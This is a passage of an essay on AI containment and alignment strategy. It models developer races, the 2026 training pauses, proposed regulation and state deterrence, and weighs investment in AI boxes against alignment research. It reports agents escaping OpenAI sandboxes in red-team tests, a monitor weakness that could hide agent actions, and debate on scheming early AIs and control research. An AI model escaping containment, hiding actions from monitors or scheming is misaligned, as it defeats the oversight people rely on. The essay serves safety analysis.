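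He thinks the truth probably lies between the two models. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between 2/3 and 1, and a coordination game when d is between 1 and 2. Neither player starts when d is above 2.

Both players in the model know the damage d, whereas real developers disagree about it. If one puts it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, the optimist starts. If the risk is shared, the pessimist then has a reason to start too, so the least worried developer can set the risk for everyone. States may also accept more danger because they fear losing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. It contrasts this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton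 set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### What a box does to the payoffs

Conitzer's players can start or hold back, but a developer could also run the process in a container. Suppose a box removes 80% of the expected damage from one process but also loses part of that process's benefit of 1. If d is 3/4 and the risks add up, the box reduces its owner's expected damage by 0.6, so the owner will use it if the lost benefit is less than that. It also reduces the rival's expected damage by 0.6, so the two players together should accept a loss of up to 1.2. If the loss is between 0.6 and 1.2, each developer will leave out a box that would make the two of them better off overall.

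| Cost of the box | Both use one | Only this player does | Only the rival does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

If containment lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, each developer does better to contain its AI whatever its rival does. Both then gain 0.6, whereas each would lose 0.5 if neither used containment. If containment lowers the payoff by 0.7, neither developer uses it and each loses 0.5, although they would have broken even if both had used it.

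If the risk is shared, developers may not use containment even when it lowers their payoffs only slightly. Suppose d is 3/2 and using a box takes only 0.1 from a developer's payoff. Against a rival without a box, a developer with one still faces the full damage, so it gets −0.6 instead of −0.5. If both use boxes, each gets 0.6, and neither would want to give its box up. Even with so small a reduction, containment may therefore depend on each developer's confidence that the other is using it.

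These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much developers lose by containing their AI. Some isolation seems possible without losing much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October with internet access blocked. In the single trial on sycophancy, Anthropic's research agents did about as well without the internet as with it. But both measures are much less restrictive than a box that lets out only a few short answers, which would remove most of the benefit.

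Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. A reputation for good containment could therefore offset some of the competitive disadvantage of containment. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

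### How much lead a developer can spend

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Chan and colleagues cite Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers cannot contain them. Four months would be enough for two of the two-month repairs in the earlier examples. A developer can use up that lead only once, unless its rivals slow down too.

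Leads over other companies are also short. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The four-month gap is only a rough guide to how long a developer could safely wait. It measures how soon open models match the capabilities of closed ones, but an intelligence explosion also needs enough hardware to run a huge artificial workforce. Most people who download a model have far less hardware than that, though a large company or a government might have enough. Theft could also eliminate the lead overnight, because the developer's containment would not cover a stolen copy. Chan and colleagues point out that a short gap has one advantage, because it is harder for one actor to gain unchecked power when capabilities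 spread quickly.

### The pauses of 2026

After the containment failures of the summer, both leading companies gave up some time.

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some AI training | Two weeks | Over |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
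| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Still in force, until at least January |

Fortune (2026) called the summer pauses a shift for an industry locked in a race, and noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. The companies were responding to events, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

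During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. The pause gave OpenAI time to find and repair many flaws, but outsiders could not confirm that it was long enough to make the environments secure.

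Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four that did not follow an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wants the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, smaller internal research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei says the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

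Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the company. This is only weak evidence that caution does a developer little financial harm, because a broker recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of a takeoff from dangerous capability, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add 84 days in total.

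Amodei argued for much more time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. One year is nearly nine six-week delays, and three times the gap between closed and open models. No company could delay that long alone and expect to stay ahead. The pauses therefore show that developers will accept a modest loss, especially after a public failure, but they reveal little about whether a developer would give up first place.

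### Making restraint binding

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it.

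Whether such a promise works depends on which of Conitzer's games the companies are playing. In the coordination game, each company wants to keep its promise as long as the others keep theirs, so they mainly need reliable information about one another. Anthropic has started to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who can check what the company does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company gains by breaking its promise even when it knows the others are keeping theirs, so the agreement also needs a penalty.

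Amodei accepts that companies cannot regulate themselves, because a single one that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law he proposes for frontier companies. Regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency said so, before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, though safety work would be exempt. That would limit a company to between four and six such generations a year. The law would also block models above capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but Amodei leaves it to an agency to set the thresholds.

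OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level before moving up to the next. The leaders want common rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones, but UA.News points out that they don't say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, but OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently.

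Rivals that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei therefore wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

The proposals by Chan and colleagues come closest to mandatory containment. They suggest requiring isolated environments for some automated research, which would make it harder for the AI to escape and for outsiders to steal its weights. They also suggest limiting capability gains and having governments prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. A rule that applied to every developer would make containment much less of a competitive disadvantage.

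Such rules would be hard to verify. Companies first use their most capable systems internally, where outsiders may see nothing. An inspector could probably check a known data centre for outside connections more easily than assess how capable its newest model is, since researchers have no agreed measure of capability. But neither check would reveal a secret project elsewhere. Amodei raises the same problem of hidden violations for any agreement with an authoritarian government.

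### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary moratorium, because military forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose relying instead on the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would start with spying, then escalate to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists by default, because data centres are easy to damage and very expensive to protect.

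In terms of Conitzer's game, the threat of sabotage deters a developer only if a disabled project leaves it worse off than not starting. If risks add up and d is 3/4, starting alone is worth 1/4 of the benefit. A 50% chance that a rival will disable the project cuts this to 1/8, which is still better than nothing. To deter the developer at those odds, failure must cause a loss of more than 1/4 of the benefit. Losing a data centre worth billions might be enough.

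Deterrence is a poor substitute for containment because a rival would have two reasons to attack. The other state might lose control of a superintelligence, or it might keep control and become far more powerful. Perfect containment would remove only the first reason. Isolating the AI could even make matters worse by blocking quieter forms of sabotage, leaving physical attack as the main option. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so inspectors would have to be able to tell whether a facility was built to contain an AI or to keep rivals out.

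"Superintelligence Strategy" recognizes the danger of escalation. It recommends that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, and that they build large data centres far from cities. It also suggests that AI inspectors could report whether a site is complying without revealing its secrets. The paper calls this idea speculative, and each state would still have to trust the inspector.

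### Power and delay

The power to restrict AI research is open to abuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except a favourite. Mandatory isolation is also risky because the few people with access to a contained system could secretly use its abilities against other institutions. Independent auditors inside the companies would reduce both risks if they were free to report what they found. Critics have also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but how well this addresses the accusation depends on where the agency sets the cutoff.

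Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Conitzer's model leaves out such wider benefits, since a player in it gains nothing from the other's success. If each process also brought the other player a benefit of 1/2, and d were 3/4, the players would be no worse off if both started than if neither did. The harm from delay is a stronger objection to a halt than to isolation, because a contained AI could still help to find cures, although people would need time to check its work before using it.

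## Which timelines favour containment and which favour alignment

People trying to make an intelligence explosion safer have to divide limited money and staff between containment and alignment. Progress on alignment helps whether it comes before or during the explosion. Containment helps only during the explosion, by keeping people safe while they finish the alignment work. It is therefore most useful when little time remains before the explosion and the takeoff is slow enough to leave plenty of time once it begins. If the takeoff is sudden, a short timeline is a poor reason to put containment first.

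### A model of the choice

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

P = F(T) + h × [F(T + D) − F(T)]

- P is the chance that people solve alignment before an unaligned AI gets free.
- F(t) is the chance that they have solved it after t years of work at today's pace.
- T is the number of years until the explosion starts.
- D is the amount of alignment work they can do while the box holds, also in years at today's pace.
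- h is the chance that the box holds that long.

The term F(T) covers the futures in which researchers solve alignment before the explosion and don't need the box. The rest of the expression covers the futures in which they need the extra work to solve it, and that work helps only if the box holds.

Suppose F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/20). Researchers then have a steady chance of about 5% a year and reach even odds after about 14 years.

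D is measured in years of work at today's pace, so five years of work could take five calendar years, or one if AI makes alignment research five times as fast. Calendar time still matters with AI help, because the same AI gets more done in a longer period. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, makes this point about AIs that do most or all of the alignment work.

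### Three cases

The table compares raising h by 10 percentage points with making alignment work 10% faster both before and during the explosion.

| Case | T | D | h | P | Gain from a better box | Gain from faster alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and gradual | 2 years | 5 years | 50% | 19.5% | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Soon and sudden | 2 years | 5 months | 10% | 9.7% | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
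| Late and gradual | 15 years | 5 years | 50% | 58.0% | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |

In the soon and gradual case, F(2) is 9.5% and F(7) is 29.5%, so the work done in the box could add 20 points. A box that holds half the time adds 10 of them, which makes P 19.5%. Raising h from 50% to 60% adds two more points. If research is faster instead, the two years before the explosion are equivalent to 2.2 years at the original pace, and the total of seven is equivalent to 7.7. With h at 50%, this raises P to 21.2%.

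In the soon and sudden case, even a perfect box would raise P only from 9.7% to 11.4%, because five months of work is too little to change much. In the late and gradual case, researchers do most of their work before anyone needs a box, so they benefit from faster research for 15 years. A late, sudden takeoff favours alignment even more strongly. With T at 15 years and the same weak box as in the soon and sudden case, better containment raises P by 0.1 percentage points and faster alignment research raises it by 3.4.

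All these inputs are invented, and the comparison assumes that the two improvements require the same resources, though nobody has measured what either would require. Modest changes to the inputs can also reverse the 0.3-point difference in the soon and gradual case.

### What reverses the order

When T and D are short compared with the 20 years in the formula, F is close to a straight line, and P is roughly proportional to T + hD. Raising h by 10 points then adds 0.1 × D, while working 10% faster adds 0.1 × (T + hD). The box is the better investment when

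(1 − h) × D > T

The work that the present box would fail to protect has to exceed the work that people can do before the explosion. In the soon and gradual case, the box would fail to protect 2.5 years of work, and people can do 2 years of work before the explosion. The corresponding figures are about 0.4 and 2 in the soon and sudden case, and 2.5 and 15 in the late and gradual case.

The full formula gives slightly different turning points. With the other inputs unchanged, these changes reverse the order:

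- In the soon and gradual case, faster alignment work becomes the better choice if the explosion is more than about 2.9 years away, if D is below about 3.6 years, or if the box already has a better than 72% chance of holding.
- In the soon and sudden case, the better box comes out ahead if D is above about 2.3 years. AI would have to make alignment research more than five times as fast for people to do that much in five months.
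- In the late and gradual case, the better box comes out ahead only if D is above about 21 years.

Costs can also reverse the order. The better box loses its advantage in the soon and gradual case if it costs 21% more than the faster research. It would be the better choice in the late and gradual case only if it cost less than a third as much as the research, and in the soon and sudden case only if it cost about a fifth as much.

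The results also depend on the shape of F. The formula allows a breakthrough at any time, but alignment might require a series of steps that nobody can rush. Suppose researchers have no chance of success in the first five years of work and the usual 5% chance each year after that. In the soon and gradual case, the better box then adds 1.0 point and faster research adds 1.6, because faster research leaves more time after the five-year minimum. In the soon and sudden case, neither improvement helps, and only a delay would.

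### Whether slow alignment is a reason to start with the box

The model only partly supports the usual argument for putting containment first, which is that alignment is slow and isolation is a concrete engineering task. If alignment is slow, the work done in the box is slow too. Replacing the 20 in the formula with 100 makes alignment much harder, but the box still leads faster research by a small margin in the soon and gradual case, with a gain of 0.48 points against 0.42. Replacing it with 10 doesn't reverse the order either.

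The other half of the argument is better. If engineers know how to improve a box and nobody knows how to speed up alignment research, then raising h by 10 points may be far easier than speeding that research up by 10%. This is plausible for today's sandboxes, which have obvious faults to repair, but it becomes doubtful once the contained system is much more capable than the people containing it.

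Bostrom's view of containment as a supplement depends on this doubt. A low h doesn't by itself make box research less worthwhile in the model, since raising h from zero to 10% helps as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. But if he is right that no box will hold a superintelligence, no amount of research can achieve that first 10%. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a reconstruction of his argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, therefore concludes that people need control methods based on an AI's values.

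Bostrom's view is more favourable to containment when people could plausibly confine an early system. The choice between containment and alignment then depends mainly on how much useful work they could do while it is confined.

### How much work the box makes possible

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asks what a developer should do if it expects to automate its top researchers within two or three years and will accept a delay of at most three months. He assumes no major alignment breakthrough comes first and sets two minimum conditions. First, the developer must secure its model weights to a very high standard, so that neither a thief nor the model itself can copy them out. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, either because it has no hidden goal or because the developer can stop it from acting on one.

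He would make monitoring and AI control among his highest priorities. AI control means safety measures that should work even if the AI tries to get around them. It includes containment and checks on the AI's work. If people can read a model's reasoning and trust it, he would make monitoring the main defence and keep other control measures in reserve. If they can't, he would rely mainly on the other measures and keep monitoring in reserve.

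These priorities make sense if one accepts his hope that the AI could then compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. With T at 2 years, h at 50% and D at 100 years, the better box adds 9.0 points and faster alignment work by people adds only 0.6, so almost everything depends on keeping that one year safe.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, doubts that the year would produce what Hobbhahn hopes for. He thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems. Without intending to deceive anyone, an early AI is likely to contribute to that danger by producing "slop", alignment research that looks sound but isn't. The developer then believes it has solved alignment and builds a superintelligence. Wentworth accepts other researchers' estimates of a 2% to 20% chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but he argues that control research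 addresses only a small part of the total risk because it concentrates on deliberate subversion by early systems.

In the model, much of this disagreement is about D. Better containment still comes out slightly ahead if 4 of Hobbhahn's 100 years are real progress and the rest is slop, but faster human research comes out ahead if only 3 are. The evidence on automated alignment research can't distinguish between these figures, because that research has succeeded on problems with measurable answers.

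Slop can also do harm. Suppose that in the soon and gradual case, work done in the box that would otherwise have succeeded has some chance of leading people to release a misaligned AI. Once that chance exceeds about 27%, faster alignment work becomes the better investment. This assumes that people working without the AI don't make the same mistake, which is optimistic.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, accepted in his reply to Wentworth that control has these limits, but found them very unconvincing as a reason to give it less than about 20% of all safety research. He thought preventing an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research would be good in almost any future. He did not calculate the 20% figure, and thought a full calculation would require detailed forecasts of AI development. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had argued the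 main point, whether scheming by early systems is likely and hard to fix.

A commenter illustrated Wentworth's two stages with assumed figures: a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The same sum of money could cut either the early risk to 5% or the later risk to 98%. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9% without the money, 0.95% if it goes to control and 1.8% if it goes to alignment. The commenter concluded that both uses were worth billions of dollars, but on these figures funding alignment raises the chance of survival by 18 times as much as funding control.

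The result depends on which stage is more dangerous. If superintelligence carried only a 5% risk and the money could halve either risk, control would add 4.75 percentage points and alignment 2.25. Wentworth's priorities therefore follow from his pessimism about the later stage. Someone who accepted his two stages but expected researchers to have done most of the alignment work before the later stage could still put control first.

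In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has since modelled two timing variables close to T and D: the time until AGI is ready and the length of a deliberate pause before its release. He expects safety research to make moderate progress before AGI, then speed up sharply once researchers have the real system to study. He expects the fastest gains in the first weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. For many of the inputs he tries, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

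He also suggests that a small change in the length of the pause may matter more than a similar change in the date of AGI. This is plausible only if work goes much faster during the pause. In the soon and gradual case, an extra year before the explosion adds 3.9 points. An extra year of pause adds as much only if people do about 2.4 years of work, at today's pace, in that year.

However, his paper should not be read as a case for containment. The basic calculation puts the catastrophic risk at the moment of launch, so it leaves out the possibility that containment fails during the pause. It also considers only people alive now, who may die while they wait for cures, and in some scenarios it favours reaching AGI sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The formula for P doesn't account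 for any harm from waiting, so it can't settle that dispute.

### Work that has to start early

The three cases treat an improvement as available as soon as someone pays for it. Babcock and colleagues argue that a good container would take longer, because standards have long lead times and software usually needs years of development and inspection before people trust it with safety. They therefore wanted work on containment to begin in 2016, even though a dangerous AGI might be decades away, so that developers would have time to fit containers into their normal tools without having to get everything right on the first attempt.

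This complicates the argument for containment on short timelines. If a new kind of container needs four years of use before people trust it and the explosion is two years away, it may arrive too late. Quicker improvements could still help, such as checking configurations, closing unnecessary connections and adding alarms. Babcock and colleagues also propose exercises in which a security researcher plays the contained AI and tries to get out, which a company could organize in weeks. Ambitious container designs make more sense when the explosion is a decade or more away, but the model also favours alignment on those timelines.

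In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described a reason to wait. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who works on a specific problem early may choose the wrong one, or struggle with work that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done at the time might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. When he wrote, the typical expert forecast put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

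Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord lists correcting the overall direction of research, improving skills and organizations, and attracting people and money. An hour spent attracting people and money might be worth ten times as much early on as later. He adds that research with many consecutive steps may need a head start, but he is least sure of this point.

His argument changes what "favour alignment" should mean on a long timeline. With 15 years to go, it may be better to train more researchers than to perfect a technique for today's models. Suppose a year spent entirely on training makes everyone 10% faster afterwards. If the explosion is 15 years away, the remaining 14 years produce 15.4 years of work, slightly more than the 15 produced without training. If it is two years away, the remaining year produces 1.1 years of work instead of two. Training increases the total work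 done before the explosion only if the explosion is more than 11 years away.

Ord's advice also applies to containment. Containment designed around how current systems behave may work poorly on later ones, while general security skills stay more useful. On a short timeline there is much less reason to wait before designing containment for specific systems, because the relevant systems are already fairly similar to the ones people can study.

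### What the model leaves out

**Work that serves both aims.** The box and alignment research can each help the other, which the formula leaves out. The tests that Babcock and colleagues want to run in containers are part of alignment research. In the late and gradual case, spending on the box would be as useful as spending on faster research if the safer tests also sped up that research by about 7%.

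Alignment could help containment more than containment helps alignment, because an AI with better goals is less likely to test the limits of its box. In the soon and gradual case, if the 10% faster research also raised h by just 1.6 points, it would match the benefit of the better box. The model's only result in favour of containment is therefore easy to overturn. Some work serves both approaches. Monitoring, for example, can warn keepers of an escape attempt and show researchers how often a model misbehaves.

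Better containment may give a developer false confidence and encourage it to take risks. If a 10-point increase in h persuaded it to start the explosion six months earlier, the whole gain in the soon and gradual case would disappear. Another commenter worried that control could prevent the small disasters that would otherwise alarm people into solving the real problem. The opposite could also happen if a contained AI gave researchers convincing evidence of danger, and the people containing it published that evidence and acted on it.

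Tests inside the box may be too weak to justify the confidence people place in them. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's probability of failing a safety test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time, so a run of passes would do little to distinguish them. Such tests are better at detecting very dangerous systems, and Bostrom finds them still useful if decision-makers wait longer after failures. The formula for P assumes something much stronger, that people know when they have solved alignment.

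Wentworth points out that control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence. He gives the example of a future system whose written reasoning resembles the records of an entire society. No person could read it all, spot checks would miss the context, and some part of the record would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. A monitor that works on short transcripts might be useless on such a record. He thinks the same problem affects most alignment research on current models, so it is no reason to prefer that research to control.

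People's skills also limit how easily funders can shift a budget between containment and alignment. A security engineer can find flaws in a sandbox without knowing how to give an AI good goals, and an alignment theorist may be no help in securing a data centre. Hiring the engineer then takes little away from alignment research, so it matters less which kind of work is more valuable. Ord prefers flexible resources such as money and influence while the future is unclear, because they are easier to redirect than specialist labour.

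The model holds T fixed, but governments or developers might change it by delaying the explosion. If alignment work continued at today's pace, one extra year would add 3.9 points in the soon and gradual case and 4.4 in the soon and sudden one, both well above what either improvement adds. In the late and gradual case, the extra year would add 2.0 points, which is less than 10% faster research would add. A reader of Hobbhahn's post noted that its plan relies on technical tools and assumes that governments stay out. A plan built around government would concentrate on oversight, security and slowing the race.

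A delay also addresses an objection to using contained AI for research. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued that developers would use the same AI to speed up superintelligence research at least as much as alignment research, so alignment would never catch up. In the model, D would not grow, and h would fall because the box would have to hold stronger and stronger systems. Shlegeris replied that the objection applies to most plans that give developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

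### Dividing the effort

Most people who have to choose don't know which of the three cases they are in. In the model, that uncertainty alone is not a reason to split their effort between containment and alignment. If each case is equally likely, the better box adds 1.1 points on average and faster alignment work adds 2.0. Someone who could keep making either improvement for the same amount of effort each time should put everything into alignment. To prefer the box, they would have to be more than about 82% sure that the explosion will be soon and gradual, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two cases.

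Diminishing returns give a better argument for a mixture. The cheapest repairs to a neglected sandbox probably do far more good than the hundredth repair, and alignment research also has easier and harder projects. Suppose that the first unit of money on either side buys the improvement in the table, and each further unit on the same side buys half as much as the one before. The best use of four units is then as follows:

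| What the funder believes | Units for containment | Units for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and gradual | 2 | 2 |
| Soon and sudden | 1 | 3 |
| Late and gradual | 1 | 3 |
| All three equally likely | 2 | 2 |

Every row funds both containment and alignment. The even split in the last row is only slightly better than giving more to alignment, because on average the first unit for containment is worth only slightly more than the second for alignment. The rate of diminishing returns is also invented, and if returns fell more slowly, alignment would take a larger share. But even without precise numbers, a sensible budget includes some of both as long as the first steps on each side achieve much more per unit than the later ones. Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed change the proportions.

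Hobbhahn also favours a mixture, but for a different reason. With little time left, he expects no single method to be good enough, so he would combine several whose weaknesses don't overlap. He admits that his own list falls short of this and mostly adds strategies together in the hope of reducing risk. A commenter thought his requirements were also too absolute, since a developer with weaker security might still be lucky. If the commenter is right, a funder can judge each method by how much it reduces risk and what it costs, without treating any as indispensable.

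The right mixture will also change as people learn more. If developers found that AI could do alignment research that people could verify, D would rise, and developers would have more reason to strengthen the box that protects the work. If progress sped up so much that the box was likely to fail within months, quick repairs might still be worth making, but most of the remaining effort should go to alignment and to delaying the explosion. Studies of takeoff speed, repair times and the quality of automated research are examples of what Ord calls course setting. They are most useful early, while people can still retrain staff and move money.
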